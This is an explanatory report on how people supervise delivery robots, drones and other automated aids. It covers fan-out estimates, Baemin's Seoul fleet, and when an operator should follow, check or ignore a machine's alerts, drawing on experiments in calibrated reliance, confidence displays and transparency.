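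The point about the valve is sound, and it makes the nuclear result less relevant to robots, because when a delivery robot drives into a flower bed, the automation itself has failed. But 14 of the 18 experiments used students as participants, and Wickens and colleagues concede that not testing real operators in realistic settings was a drawback. They say the question remains open for real workplaces, and researchers were still debating it in 2024.

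### Two hours with four drones

A supervisor's attention may also fade over a shift. In a 2018 experiment in Florida, 131 students supervised four simulated drones for two hours. The drones followed their routes automatically and sent back images, which the students had 20 or 30 seconds to handle. In an easy task, they counted green diamonds among other shapes. In a harder one, they checked whether software had marked only enemy tanks, which differed slightly in shape from friendly ones. The software recommended an answer each time, and the student confirmed or changed it. Its recommendations were right 60% of the time for one group and 86.7% for the other.

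The students with the more reliable software were more accurate on both tasks and kept up their accuracy better on the tank task. After an uneven start, their scores on that task dropped by about one standard deviation during the second hour and then recovered. Those with the less reliable software held steady for about 45 minutes, then declined for an hour to two standard deviations below their starting level. They recovered in the last 15 minutes, probably because they could see on the map that the drones had nearly finished. Performance in the second hour held up much better on the diamond task.

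On the tank task, the share of the software's recommendations that students confirmed fell over the two hours, especially with the less reliable software. Students agreed with the software more often than its accuracy justified at the start, and too seldom by the end. The researchers had expected tired students to rely on the software more, to save effort. They suggest that judging its advice had become one more job, which tired students dropped.

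Part of this fall may simply reflect carelessness. The tank task had two possible answers, so a student who answered at random would agree with the software only half the time, which would look like a decision to rely on it less.

Students also let more images expire unanswered after the first 45 minutes, whichever software they used. They had only about two events a minute across all their tasks, so light work does not guarantee that a supervisor will stay alert. However, the students had to answer every image. Supervisors whose robots act without asking have less to do, and this experiment can't show how alert they would stay.

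### How many robots one person can supervise

The usual way to estimate how many robots one person can handle uses two averages. Neglect time is how long a robot performs acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator then needs to put it right. Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, describe how researchers use the two to estimate fan-out, the largest number of robots that one operator can control effectively:

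fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

A robot that runs for 57 minutes and then needs three minutes of help has a fan-out of 60 / 3, or 20.

Twenty robots would occupy the operator for every minute of the hour, and only if each robot asked for help just as the operator finished with the last. Real requests coincide. The next table assumes that they come at random, that the help takes three minutes on average but varies in length, and that robots wait their turn:

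| Robots | Time the operator is busy | Average wait for help | Robots running at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 0.7 min | 4.7 |
| 10 | 48% | 2.1 min | 9.2 |
| 15 | 70% | 4.5 min | 13.2 |
| 20 | 87% | 9.3 min | 16.5 |
| 25 | 96% | 17.8 min | 18.3 |

With 20 robots to supervise, the operator takes more than nine minutes on average to respond to a request that needs three minutes of help. That delay may be tolerable for a robot parked on a wide pavement, but not for one stuck on a crossing. To keep the average wait below one minute, the operator could supervise only six robots.

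The table's figures are still optimistic for two reasons. An operator who turns to a new robot needs time to understand its situation. If this adds a minute, each intervention takes four minutes and the fan-out drops to 15, even with perfect timing. Requests also cluster more than they would by chance, because a rainstorm or a closed street can stop several robots at once.

Crandall and colleagues replace the two averages with a simulation based on records of real sessions. It uses what vehicles did with and without an operator's attention, how long operators took to choose the next vehicle, and which one they chose. The prediction therefore depends on the operator's habits as well as the robots' abilities.

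In an experiment in the late 2000s, 64 people each directed teams of two, four, six and eight simulated vehicles. The vehicles had eight minutes to collect objects from a building before it blew up. To pick up an object, the operator had to find a city on a map, a task that stood in for identifying something in a camera image.

Larger teams collected more objects but also left more vehicles behind in the building, though neither number changed significantly between six and eight vehicles. Some participants had both software that suggested cities, which was right about 70–75% of the time, and vehicles that chose their own destinations unless the operator objected within 15 seconds. They collected more objects than participants with neither, but didn't leave significantly fewer vehicles behind.

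The simulation closely matched the number of objects that unassisted teams collected, but it slightly overestimated how many vehicles the larger teams lost, apparently because getting vehicles out in time depended on precise decisions that the records could not capture well. In general, estimates of robots per operator are less dependable for the rare moments when a late decision loses a robot than for routine output.

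### Baemin's delivery robots in Seoul

One remote operator can oversee more than 20 of Baemin's delivery robots, compared with two or three when the service began. The robots deliver groceries from a store in Gangnam, a busy district of Seoul. The service started in February 2025 with four robots and now has more than 20, according to Lee (2026) in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*. They drive more than 7,000 kilometres a month and cover 99.2% of their distance without human intervention.

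The 99.2% is a share of distance, not of journeys as the article's title has it, so many trips may still have needed help.

변 (2026) reports in *배민, 로봇 '딜리' 상용화 2년차…라이더 파트너로 키운다* that, at launch, one person had to watch two or three robots continuously on a screen. By April 2026, the number of robots per operator had passed ten. Woowa Brothers, the company that runs Baemin, attributes its gains to a monitoring system that gives operators a task only when a robot needs them.

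The company's figures suggest that this change mattered at least as much as better driving. Interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of their initial level, but the monthly distance has risen from 56 kilometres to 7,000. Unless trips have become much longer, the robots now make about a hundred times as many deliveries, so the total number of interventions has risen more than tenfold. Operators can handle the extra interventions because they no longer watch robots that are driving well.

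Probably only a few of the 20 robots are moving at any moment. The fleet covers 7,000 kilometres a month and operates 14 hours a day, which works out to about 17 kilometres per operating hour. If robots average five kilometres an hour including stops, three or four are out at a time, with more at busy periods. Supervising them is much less demanding than supervising the 20 robots in the fan-out example, which all run constantly.

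Calculating fan-out for Baemin would require the number of interventions and how long they take, and neither can be worked out from the share of distance. The remaining 0.8% comes to about 56 kilometres a month, as much as the entire fleet drove by itself in a month at launch. If a typical intervention covers ten metres, the fleet needs about 13 an hour, which at three minutes each is 40 minutes of work in every hour. If it covers 100 metres, the fleet needs little more than one an hour, and the operator could take on many more robots.

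### Unnoticed failures and uncounted help

Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026), in *Attune*, distinguish two ways of supervising robots remotely: watching their cameras continuously and responding to alerts. Baemin has moved from the first towards the second. Its operators now take the absence of an alert to mean that a robot is working properly, and they look only after the robot has detected a problem. If a robot makes a mistake without detecting it, nobody intervenes, and the distance it covers counts as unaided.

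In Los Angeles, a delivery robot from the American company Serve Robotics repeatedly bumped into a man's mobility scooter (Rojas, 2026, *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*). The company said that no remote operator was driving. Software meant to predict where pedestrians would go and give way to them had put the robot in the man's path.

Serve has since reported that new software cut supervisors' interventions by a third. In the earlier example, a cut of that size would raise the fan-out from 20 to 29. But interventions can fall either because robots make fewer errors or because they alert supervisors to a smaller share of them. Only a drop in errors is a reason to give an operator more robots.

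Deliveries can also fail without any sign of trouble on the road. *CostNav* (Kim, Seong et al., 2025) simulated 100 popcorn deliveries with each of seven navigation methods. The best method met the terms of delivery in 70 runs. In ten others the robot arrived with the food spoiled, which would count as a success if only unaided distance were measured. The remaining 20 ended with the robot tipped over or too badly knocked about to continue, so someone would have had to go and recover it. Baemin's robots are probably much more dependable, but a remote operator still could not lift one that fell over.

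Passers-by sometimes help robots that get stuck. Rojas cites a study of online videos in which seven pedestrians pushed a stuck delivery robot. The company may never learn of such help, because if the robot then drives on by itself, its record looks the same as if it had got free without help.

Staff who supervise robots in the street can be just as hard to see. For *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, Cheon and Shin (2026) spent more than 120 hours in two Seoul districts where delivery robots operate. They found workers in ordinary clothes and face masks following the robots with phones and controllers, adjusting the robots' routes and speed and fixing faults. The workers hid in nearby buildings while customers collected their orders, and came out only if someone had difficulty. In the mornings, they manually drove the robots to their waiting places.

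People who did not work for the robot company also helped. Shop staff loaded the robots, split large orders between robots and answered their alerts. Pedestrians stepped aside when a robot honked or asked to pass, and a robot blocked by a parked bicycle waited until somebody moved the bicycle.

Cheon and Shin do not name the companies, so their findings don't show that Baemin uses hidden staff. But Baemin does rely on its customers for the last part of the trip. They have to come down to the ground floor to collect their orders, which makes some hesitate to use the service, the head of the company's robotics laboratory said in 전 (2026), *2~3년뒤 로봇배달 대중화⋯라이더와 공존시대 연다*. The robots therefore don't yet have to use lifts or apartment corridors, where they might need more help.

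A ratio of robots to remote operators leaves out everyone else who keeps the robots running. If a fleet of 20 robots has one remote operator and four people following robots in the street, it has four robots per worker, and fewer if the shop staff who load them are included.

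## How much to rely on a machine of modest accuracy

An operator's reliance on a robot can be calibrated in three senses. For a robot that is right 70% of the time, the first sense is that the operator knows that figure. The second is that the operator relies on the robot in proportion to its accuracy, following it seven times out of ten. The third is that the operator follows, checks or ignores each kind of output depending on which gives the best results on average, given the consequences of each type of error.

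Researchers often blur these senses. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that they measure trust calibration and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, though the two are different ideas. A typical test varies how good a machine is and measures how much people rely on it. Someone who followed a 70% accurate machine 70% of the time and a 90% accurate machine 90% of the time would look very well calibrated on such a test, but would get worse results than necessary.

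*From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on lawyers' use of AI, defines appropriate reliance as accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones. This definition works well for scoring reliance afterwards, but in advance an operator can aim for the best result on average.

### Following a 70% machine 70% of the time

Proportional reliance, which means following a machine as often as it is right, is a form of probability matching. It lowers accuracy when the operator has no other evidence. In a two-way choice, an operator who follows a 70% accurate machine on a random 70% of occasions follows a correct answer 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and rejects a wrong one 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), for a total accuracy of 58%. Always following the machine gives 70%. With a 90% accurate machine, the loss falls from 12 percentage points to 8.

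People do make this error, though perhaps less often than early work suggested. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (*Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, 1995) gave 138 students alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten students responded roughly as often as the alarms were true.

In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) found more mixed results among 56 people running a simulated chemical plant. When 70% or 90% of alarms were right, 16 of 21 participants acted on nearly all of them, which was the best policy. When half or fewer were right, 16 of 35 ignored nearly all of them, three acted on nearly all, and 16 acted on some and ignored others. The average response rates in those groups hid these differences and looked like almost perfect matching.

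### When a check is worth its cost

The plant workers had to guess because they had no way to check an alarm. A rescuer can usually zoom in on a picture or send someone to look. Write p for the chance that a target is there, given what the machine has reported. If a check always gives the right answer, the three possible responses have these average costs:

| Response | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Ignore the place | p × cost of a miss |
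| Check it first | cost of a check |
| Act without checking | (1 − p) × cost of a needless response |

The best response is the cheapest. Checking beats ignoring if:

cost of a miss / cost of a check > 1 / p

The search drone raises 230 alerts, 40 of them at real targets, so an operator who checks them all makes 5.75 checks for each target found. Checking an alert is therefore worthwhile if missing a target is worse than making 5.75 checks. The 770 places without an alert contain ten targets, or one for every 77 checks, so checking those places is worthwhile only if missing a target is worse than making 77 checks. If a miss is as bad as, say, 50 checks, the operator should check every alert and rely on the drone where it raises none.

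Sending a team without checking the alert first makes little sense for this drone, because five out of six teams would find only a rock. It is better than checking only if p, the share of alerts that are right, is above 1 − (cost of a check / cost of a needless call-out). If a needless call-out costs as much as 40 checks, p would have to be above 97.5%.

The advice changes with the base rate and the hit rate. In the next table the false-alarm rate stays at 20%:

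| Base rate | Hit rate | Checks per target, after alerts | Checks per target, after silence | Best policy if a miss costs 50 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 80% | 50.8 | 797 | Ignore everything |
| 5% | 80% | 5.75 | 77 | Check alerts only |
| 20% | 80% | 2.0 | 17 | Check everything |
| 5% | 50% | 8.6 | 31 | Check everything |
| 5% | 95% | 5.0 | 305 | Check alerts only |

The hit rate greatly affects how safe it is to rely on the machine's silence, but hardly affects the value of checking an alert. The false-alarm rate mainly affects the value of checking an alert. At the original base rate and hit rate, cutting the false-alarm rate from 20% to 5% would reduce the average number of checks needed to find one target after alerts from 5.75 to 2.2, and raise the number after silence only from 77 to 91.

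People often fail to rely on a warning system's silence even when it is reliable. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026) let 207 people pay $5 to protect themselves against a possible $20 loss, which is worthwhile on average if the chance of the loss is above 25%. One warning source could raise false alarms but never missed a danger, so its silence meant there was none. After silence from this source, 28% of participants paid for protection, compared with 5% when the source made no errors. The researchers think participants did not distinguish between the two kinds of error.

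People showed the same caution in Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, where 80 participants could check alarms before responding. Each check took about eight seconds. If points were awarded as in the first experiment, participants gave up a little over one point on their other task with each check, and a wrong response left them four points worse off than a right one. By the rule above, checking was then worthwhile only when roughly 30% to 70% of alarms were right. But the group whose alarms were right only 10% of the time also checked almost all of them. Manzey and colleagues note that people accepted a 10% risk of a false alarm but not a 10% risk of a miss, though both errors carried the same penalty. Participants may have been following a sensible habit from real life, where a missed alarm is usually worse.

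### The operator's own evidence

A quick look at a picture can change which places deserve a full check. Suppose a shape in a silent place looks five times as likely to come from a person as from a rock. If the operator's errors are independent of the drone's, the odds of a person rise from 1 to 76 to 5 to 76, and checking pays if a miss costs more than about 16 checks. Now suppose the shape at an alert looks five times as likely to come from a rock. The odds fall from 4 to 19 to 4 to 95, and checking pays only above about 25. If a miss costs 20 checks, the operator should check the silent place and skip the alert. (The operator's best criterion for a yes-or-no answer moves with the machine's output for the same reason.)

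*Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) shows that when no further check is possible and both errors are equally serious, a worker with well-founded confidence does best by following the machine whenever that confidence is below the machine's accuracy. If the machine is 80% accurate, an operator who is 65% sure should follow it, but one who is 90% sure should not.

This rule only works if operators know when they are likely to be right. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* describes a person who is right 60% of the time alone and has an aid that is right 70% of the time. The person considers each piece of advice and accepts half of it at random. Considering the advice takes time, so the person is right only 40% of the time on the rest. Together they are right 55% of the time, which is worse than either alone. If the person accepts 70% of the good advice and 30% of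 the bad, they are right 66% of the time, still worse than if the person always obeyed the aid. To beat the aid, the person would have to judge both good and bad advice correctly more than about 78% of the time.

Deciding in advance which cases to hand over can work better. In the same paper's example, a person who correctly predicts 70% of the time whether they will succeed, and consults the aid only when they expect to fail, reaches 74% accuracy. This assumes that the prediction takes no time and that the aid does as well on the cases the person finds hard as on the others.

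*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) simulated such a rule on real answers. The rule chose between a worker's answer and an AI model's, based on the worker's stated confidence and the model's accuracy on that question. With GPT-4o, it raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%, slightly below the model's own 88.4%. With the weaker Llama-3.1-8b, the workers did better without the rule. Their confidence ratings evidently did not capture everything they knew about when to reject the weaker model's answers.

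### Time pressure and competing tasks

If a check takes 15 seconds, 77 checks take 19 minutes. Missing a lost hiker is far worse than using 19 minutes of a rescuer's time, so a team with time to spare should check everywhere, including the places where the drone flagged nothing. The drone's output matters in such a search mainly when time is short.

A team with time for only 100 checks would find about 17 targets by checking alerts, but only one by checking places without an alert. It should therefore finish the alerts first, however serious a miss is, because each check elsewhere takes time from an unchecked alert that has a 17% chance of leading to someone.

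Some alerts leave no time for a check. When an alert warns that a delivery robot is about to roll into traffic, its supervisor should stop it and then look. A needless stop may also cost less than a check, in which case checking first is never the best response. If a needless stop costs half as much as a check and a collision costs 1,000 times as much as a check, stopping is worthwhile even if only one alert in 2,000 is right. That calculation ignores the danger to other road users when a robot stops in the middle of a crossing.

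When operators have other work to do, it can be reasonable for them to follow a machine that is less accurate than they are. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) shows that when solving a problem takes effort, a rational person may accept advice even if they would be more likely than the adviser to get the answer right. How much accuracy they should give up depends on how much effort the problem takes relative to what is at stake.

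Operators do not always adjust when checks take longer. When Manzey and colleagues made a check take about 14 seconds instead of eight, people still checked most alarms, and only three of 60 ignored more than 80% of them. By the same rough calculation as before, a check now lost about as much as it could ever gain. Adding another task did affect how participants dealt with alarms. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (Drnec, Marathe and colleagues, 2016) also reports that people under a high workload may misuse poor automation even when they say they have little trust in it.

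The level of reliance that suits the operator may not suit the organisation. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model workers who choose whether to do a task by hand, hand it to an AI system, or hand it over and check the result. In their illustration, the worker succeeds 75% of the time by hand and the AI 65%. A worker at the midpoint of the model's efficiency scale who is bad at spotting the AI's errors does best by handing over everything and checking nothing. This saves the worker effort, but success falls from 75% to 65% and the organisation is worse off. An equally efficient worker who is much better at spotting errors also hands over everything but checks the results, and success rises to about 80%.

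Neither worker in this example is biased or misinformed. Huang and colleagues also show that a tiny difference in ability can shift a worker from doing every task by hand to delegating all of them. A manager who sees a sudden drop in checking should therefore look at how much time and effort checking takes before concluding that the operators trust the machine too much.

Organisations can also discourage reliance. *Barriers to AI Adoption* models a worker whose evaluator penalises relying on the machine. This worker will overrule the machine even when less likely than it to be right. If the penalty is worth ten percentage points of accuracy, a worker whose machine is right 80% of the time will keep their own answer whenever they are more than 70% sure of it.

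### When to follow, check, ignore or switch off

These cases lead to the following policy:

| Policy | When it gives the best result |
|---|---|
| Follow an alert without checking | A needless response costs less than a check, or nearly all alerts are right |
| Check an alert | A miss costs more than the checks needed to find one target among the alerts, and a needless response is expensive |
| Ignore an alert | A miss costs less than those checks, and responding blindly would cost even more |
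| Rely on silence | A miss costs less than the checks needed to find one target among the silent places |
| Switch the machine off | Nothing it reports would change what the operator does, or attending to it costs more than it saves |

An operator who lacks the time or means to check an alert should act on it if p is above the threshold at which the machine should raise one. In setting that threshold, the cost of a false alarm is the cost of a needless response.

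Ugarov and colleagues give a formula for what an alarm is worth. Applied to a machine whose alerts prompt checks, it becomes:

value = cost of the best policy without the machine − cost of checking the alerts − cost of the targets it misses

If the result is negative, the value is zero, because the operator can ignore the machine. Suppose missing a target is as bad as making 20 checks. Without the search drone, the operator can check all 1,000 places or miss all 50 targets, which is equally bad. With it, the operator makes 230 checks and misses ten targets, which is equivalent to 430 checks, so the drone saves the equivalent of 570. The saving is smaller if a miss is equivalent to more or fewer than 20 checks. It falls to zero below 5.75 checks, because even the places the drone flags aren't worth checking, and above 77, because every place is worth checking. Above 77, the drone may still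 be worth flying if the team is short of time, because the team can use its alerts to decide where to look first.

Switching off an alarm because it is a nuisance can be a serious mistake. Ugarov and colleagues cite the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, where a gas blowout killed 11 workers in 2010. The general safety alarm had been off so that false alarms would not wake people at 3 a.m., which may have added to the death toll. When a miss can kill the whole crew, many false alarms are worth putting up with, even though lost sleep matters.

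### Unknown base rates and misleading averages

Operators seldom know the base rate they would need to calculate p, but for alerts they can estimate p from the share of checked alerts that turn out to be right. That share already reflects the base rate. If seven of the first 40 alerts are right, the true share is probably between 9% and 32%, so finding a target takes between about three and 11 checks on average. Even if it takes 11, the operator should check the alerts if missing a target is as bad as making 50 checks.

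Silence is much harder to assess, because somebody has to search places where the machine found nothing. If a team checked 100 of the drone's 770 silent places at random, it would have about a one in four chance of finding none of the ten missed targets. Even if the team found no targets, the miss rate could plausibly be as high as about 3%, or one target in 33 places. The team could then rely on silence if missing a target were as bad as making 20 checks, but not if it were as bad as making 50.

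Knowing the base rate may not be enough either. Meyer and Kuchar cite many experiments in which people adjusted their criterion too little for base rates and payoffs. Ugarov and colleagues told participants the base rate every time, but participants still gave it too little weight. Operators may therefore do better with a simple policy worked out in advance than with a figure they must combine with others in their heads.

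Another objection is that a machine can be much better or worse than its average in some conditions. Suppose the search drone finds 95% of targets by day and 65% at dusk, and does half its work in each. Its average hit rate is still 80%, but where it reports nothing, finding one target takes 305 checks by day and only 44 at dusk. If missing a target is as bad as making 60 checks, the operator should check those places at dusk, but an operator using the average of 77 checks would not. If darkness stops the software from finding anyone, as it did in *AegisBench*, the drone's silence is uninformative, and one target turns up for every 20 checks.

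Lee and See's idea of functional specificity, which *From Process to Evidence* applies to lawyers, means trusting particular functions and modes of a system according to what each can do, instead of trusting the system as a whole. An operator therefore needs a separate policy for each condition they can recognise that changes the machine's accuracy. Splitting the records too finely leaves too few cases to estimate accuracy in each condition, so it makes sense to start with the conditions most likely to affect it, such as light and ground cover.

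### Responsibility

Law or morality may require a person to check even when the expected cost favours relying on the machine. The calculation can include some moral concerns by giving a miss more weight. A rescue service that considers a death worse than its budget implies can treat a miss as worse than 77 checks and also search places where the machine detected nothing. Changing the weight of a miss cannot account for a duty about how someone makes a decision. The European Union's data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to certain significant decisions based solely on automated processing, and that right does not depend on the machine's accuracy. *From Process to Evidence* likewise lists reviewing an AI tool's output before relying on it among lawyers' duties.

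A required check is useful only if the person doing it can contribute something. Douer and Meyer distinguish role responsibility, the duties an organisation assigns to someone, from causal responsibility, what that person actually contributes to the outcome. They cite a weapons operator alone in a room who presses a button to authorise firing whenever a light comes on. The operator has role responsibility but no information of their own, so their contribution to the outcome is negligible.

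Their measure of human responsibility, the share of uncertainty about the operator's action that remains once the machine's output is known, can show how much each policy leaves to the operator. These are the values for the search drone if checks are perfect:

| Operator's policy | Human responsibility |
|---|---|
| Sends a team to every alert without checking | 0 |
| Checks alerts and relies on silence | 0.63 |
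| Checks everything | 0.80 |

An operator who checks only the alerts has considerable influence overall but none over the 770 places without an alert, where ten people may be waiting. If one of them died, an inquiry could not use the 0.63 to assign blame. Douer and Meyer say that the measure is an average over many cases and does not assess responsibility for a single past event.

Some students in Douer and Meyer's 2019 experiments relied too much on their own judgment. They had a d′ of 1 and sorted items with the help of a machine with a d′ of 2.3. An ideal operator's responsibility would have been 12%, but the students' was 46% in one experiment and 43% in the other. Together, the students and the machine had a d′ of 2.0 in both experiments, so the students would have made fewer errors by always following the machine's classifications.

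An organisation that requires a check for moral or legal reasons should therefore work out how much extra work it creates. Suppose one miss is as bad as having to do 50 extra checks. For every 1,000 places, searching those the drone did not flag takes 770 checks and prevents 10 misses, which are equivalent to 500 checks, so the requirement adds a net burden of 270 checks. The organisation may reasonably accept that burden. It then has to give operators the time, independent evidence and authority to overrule the machine, or they will take the blame for decisions they could not influence.

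## What helps operators rely on a machine to the right degree

Designers and trainers can achieve more by helping operators tell good outputs from bad ones than by only raising or lowering reliance across the board. Suppose a machine gives advice on 100 choices between two options, and 80 pieces of advice are right. An operator who follows a random 70% of the advice makes 62 correct choices. Following a random 90% raises that to 74. An operator who follows 90% of the good advice but only 40% of the bad makes 84 correct choices, four more than by always following the machine.

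### Stating the machine's reliability

Telling operators how accurate a machine is spares them the dozens or hundreds of observations they would need to work it out themselves, but the benefit seems small. In Schuler's 2024 experiments, knowing the figure made people adapt only slightly faster. People also do not always believe the figure they are given.

Telling operators which errors a machine makes may help more than giving its overall accuracy. In the 2021 mine-detection experiment by Knocton and colleagues, an aid with a lenient setting made students more willing to report mines if they did not know its false-alarm rate. For a rescuer using the search drone, "one in six alerts is right, and one in 77 places without an alert hides a target" would be far more useful than "80% accurate".

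Operators can also learn why a machine makes errors. In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) cite earlier research in which such explanations maintained people's trust in automation and their use of it. This is good only if the machine is reliable enough to use, and an explanation could also make people too forgiving of an unreliable one.

A stated accuracy is also the same for every output, so an operator can use it to estimate how often errors will occur but not which outputs are likely to be wrong.

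### Stating reliability for the present conditions

Giving operators a separate accuracy figure for each condition gives them a reason to follow the machine in some conditions and check it in others. Without such figures, people adjust their reliance in the right direction but not by enough. In the second experiment in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, an aid advised 56 students how to steer a ship to avoid a collision. The aid was right on all of the easy problems that called for a turn and on 73% of the moderate ones, but the share of its advice that students followed fell only from 81% to 73%. The students could have been told to follow all of the advice on easy problems.

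Reliable hit rates for each condition are hard to obtain. If a test at dusk includes ten people and the software finds seven, its true hit rate could plausibly be from 35% to 93%. The operator also has to recognise which condition applies. This is easy at dusk, but few rescuers would know that the software had never trained on pictures of heather. Where a sensor can measure the condition, as with light or altitude, the machine can select the right figure itself.

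### Graded alerts and confidence displays

A graded alert shows how strong the machine's evidence is. The search drone could keep its usual threshold but mark an alert as strong if the score would also have passed the strict threshold. Over the same 1,000 places, its alerts would divide like this:

| Alert | Places | Real targets | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 74 | 26 | 35% |
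| Weak | 156 | 14 | 9% |
| All alerts | 230 | 40 | 17% |

A team with time for only 74 checks would find 26 targets by checking the strong alerts, but about 13 if all the alerts looked the same. Marking the strong alerts gives the team information that a plain alert leaves out, even though the software is no more accurate.

People do not always use that information. In the ship experiment, half of the students saw a confidence figure beside each piece of advice. They followed 75.3% of the advice, compared with 72.2% for the other students, and steered no more safely. Neither difference was significant. Students who saw the figures also followed slightly more of the wrong advice, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

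This is weak evidence against confidence displays in general, because the figures were poorly matched to the aid's accuracy:

| Problem | Confidence shown | Advice that was right |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75–80% | 9 of 9 |
| Moderate | 70–74% | 8 of 11 |
| Hard | 65–69% | 7 of 12 |

The aid's accuracy varied by about 40 percentage points, but the confidence figures varied by 15 at most. A student who saw "76%" could not know that the advice was certain to be right. Every figure was also well above 50%, so a student with no opinion should have followed the advice every time, with or without the display. The paper cites several earlier studies in which confidence figures did help.

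Even a better-scaled figure might not be enough. In Bartlett and McCarley's experiments, people made poor use of a highly accurate aid that also gave an estimate of its certainty.

### Tired operators and their own confidence

To use a confidence display well, operators have to compare the machine's confidence with their own, so their own confidence must also be higher when they are right than when they are wrong. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) tested what happens to this confidence during a night without sleep in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*.

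Thirty-six active-duty military personnel trained in this work searched sonar scans of the seabed for threats. An aid drew a dashed circle around objects that might be the main target, and participants accepted or rejected each circle. They also rated their confidence in every object they reported, from 1 to 5. Each person did one session with the aid and one without it while rested, then two more with the aid as the night went on.

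| | Rested, no aid | Rested, with aid | After midnight, with aid | 7 a.m., with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets found | 78.7% | 79.4% | 80.5% | 78.3% |
| Sensitivity (A′) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Match of confidence to accuracy | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

A′ measures sensitivity and, unlike d′, doesn't assume bell curves. The last row is roughly the chance that a correct report got a higher confidence rating than a wrong one, so 0.5 would mean confidence was uninformative.

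Detection held steady through the night, but participants became worse at judging when they were right. Their confidence in correct reports did not change, while their average confidence in false alarms rose from 2.1 to 2.5. They also trusted the aid less, although it behaved the same way in every session. A team leader looking only at hit rates would have missed both changes. The poorer judgment could matter a great deal, because commanders use these confidence ratings to decide what to send to investigate a threat.

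The drop from 0.75 to 0.70 is small, and the statistical evidence for it is moderate. The experiment can't show that the aid protected people from fatigue, because nobody worked without it while tired. Participants had also had more practice by the later sessions, which may have hidden some loss of performance. The aid brought no measurable benefit even to rested participants.

### Showing the machine's reasons

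If operators can see how a machine reached its advice, they can check it for mistakes instead of guessing whether it is right. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 193 people, mostly students, who managed uninhabited vehicles on a screen.

In each of 120 missions, participants chose which of two vehicles to send to a search area. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover the vehicle, and the weight of each factor changed between missions. Hazards on a vehicle's path, such as thunderstorms, also changed its scores. An aid called the Recommender proposed one vehicle as Plan A and offered the other as Plan B. It sometimes left out a hazard or miscalculated its effect, but Plan A could still be the better choice.

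All participants saw the Recommender's final scores for both vehicles. Half also saw which hazards it had considered and how much each had raised or lowered the scores. They could compare these hazards with those on the map and spot an omission by its missing symbol. The Recommender was reliable on 65% of missions for some participants and 90% for others.

A participant scored a hit by accepting a correct Plan A and correctly judging whether the Recommender's information was accurate. When the display showed only the final scores, people with the 65% aid scored fewer hits than people with the 90% aid. The published averages and test statistics imply a gap of nine or ten percentage points. With the fuller display, the gap was not statistically significant. People who saw the fuller display also decided faster, in an average of 13.5 seconds instead of 18.0, and reported a lower workload.

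Gegoff and colleagues conclude that showing the aid's reasons removed the extra disuse caused by low reliability. The hit measure makes this a little less certain, because accepting the right plan but misjudging the information was not scored as a hit. Part of the improvement may therefore come from a better understanding of the aid's errors, which is also useful.

The fuller display did not help people catch the rare errors of the better aid. They rejected 65% of the 90% accurate aid's wrong plans with the fuller display and 67% without it. People using the 65% accurate aid with the fuller display rejected 76% of its wrong plans. This is probably because people look less closely at a mostly accurate aid's reasons, however clearly it shows them. The evidence on wrong plans is thinner than the evidence on hits, because the 90% accurate aid gave inaccurate information on only about 12 missions,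 and some of those plans were still correct.

*Transparent systems, opaque results* seems to suggest the opposite, but the confidence figure it tested gives the operator nothing to check, whereas the Recommender's list of hazards could be compared with the map. The ship aid's other form of transparency had more promising results. In the paper's first experiment, 72 students learned beforehand that the aid took into account the rules for avoiding collisions at sea, which favour turning right. The students followed 61% of its correct advice to turn left, compared with 48% in an earlier study whose aid ignored the rules. They also followed less of its wrong advice, 68% compared with 85%.

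That pattern is desirable, but it comes from comparing two separate studies, and the aid changed between them along with the instructions. We therefore cannot tell how much of the difference was due to the explanation.

A meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, which the paper cites, found that transparency greatly improved the accuracy of people working with automation and also made them depend on it more. Greater dependence is welcome when the aid is good, but if the aid is poor, an explanation that sounds convincing and gives operators nothing to check could do harm.

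Understanding also matters to people who use automation every day. Balfe and colleagues observed experienced railway signallers working with a system that sets routes for trains, and measured their trust with a questionnaire. Understanding the system was the strongest element of their trust, whereas most laboratory studies find that trust depends mainly on how reliable and competent a machine is. The system does not show which route it will set next, so signallers must predict this from experience and step in before it acts. The study measured trust, so it can't show whether signallers who understood the system intervened at better moments.

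Many robots cannot list the reasons for their output. The Recommender could, because it added up a few known factors, but a neural network that marks a spot in a picture has no such list of factors. A search drone can at least show the operator the picture.

### Practice that includes failures

Operators who have only seen a robot succeed don't know what its failures look like, and ordinary practice may not show them any. If a robot fails once in 200 attempts, an operator who watches 50 attempts has a 78% chance of seeing no failure. Trainers therefore have to stage failures so that operators learn to recognize them.

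Staged failures can make operators overestimate how often the robot fails. An operator who sees ten failures in those 50 attempts might conclude that the robot fails a fifth of the time, so the trainer should say that the real rate is far lower. The order may also matter. In Holland and Neyedli's 2025 experiment, the first block of trials seemed to set people's trust for the rest of the session, which is a reason to include failures from the start.

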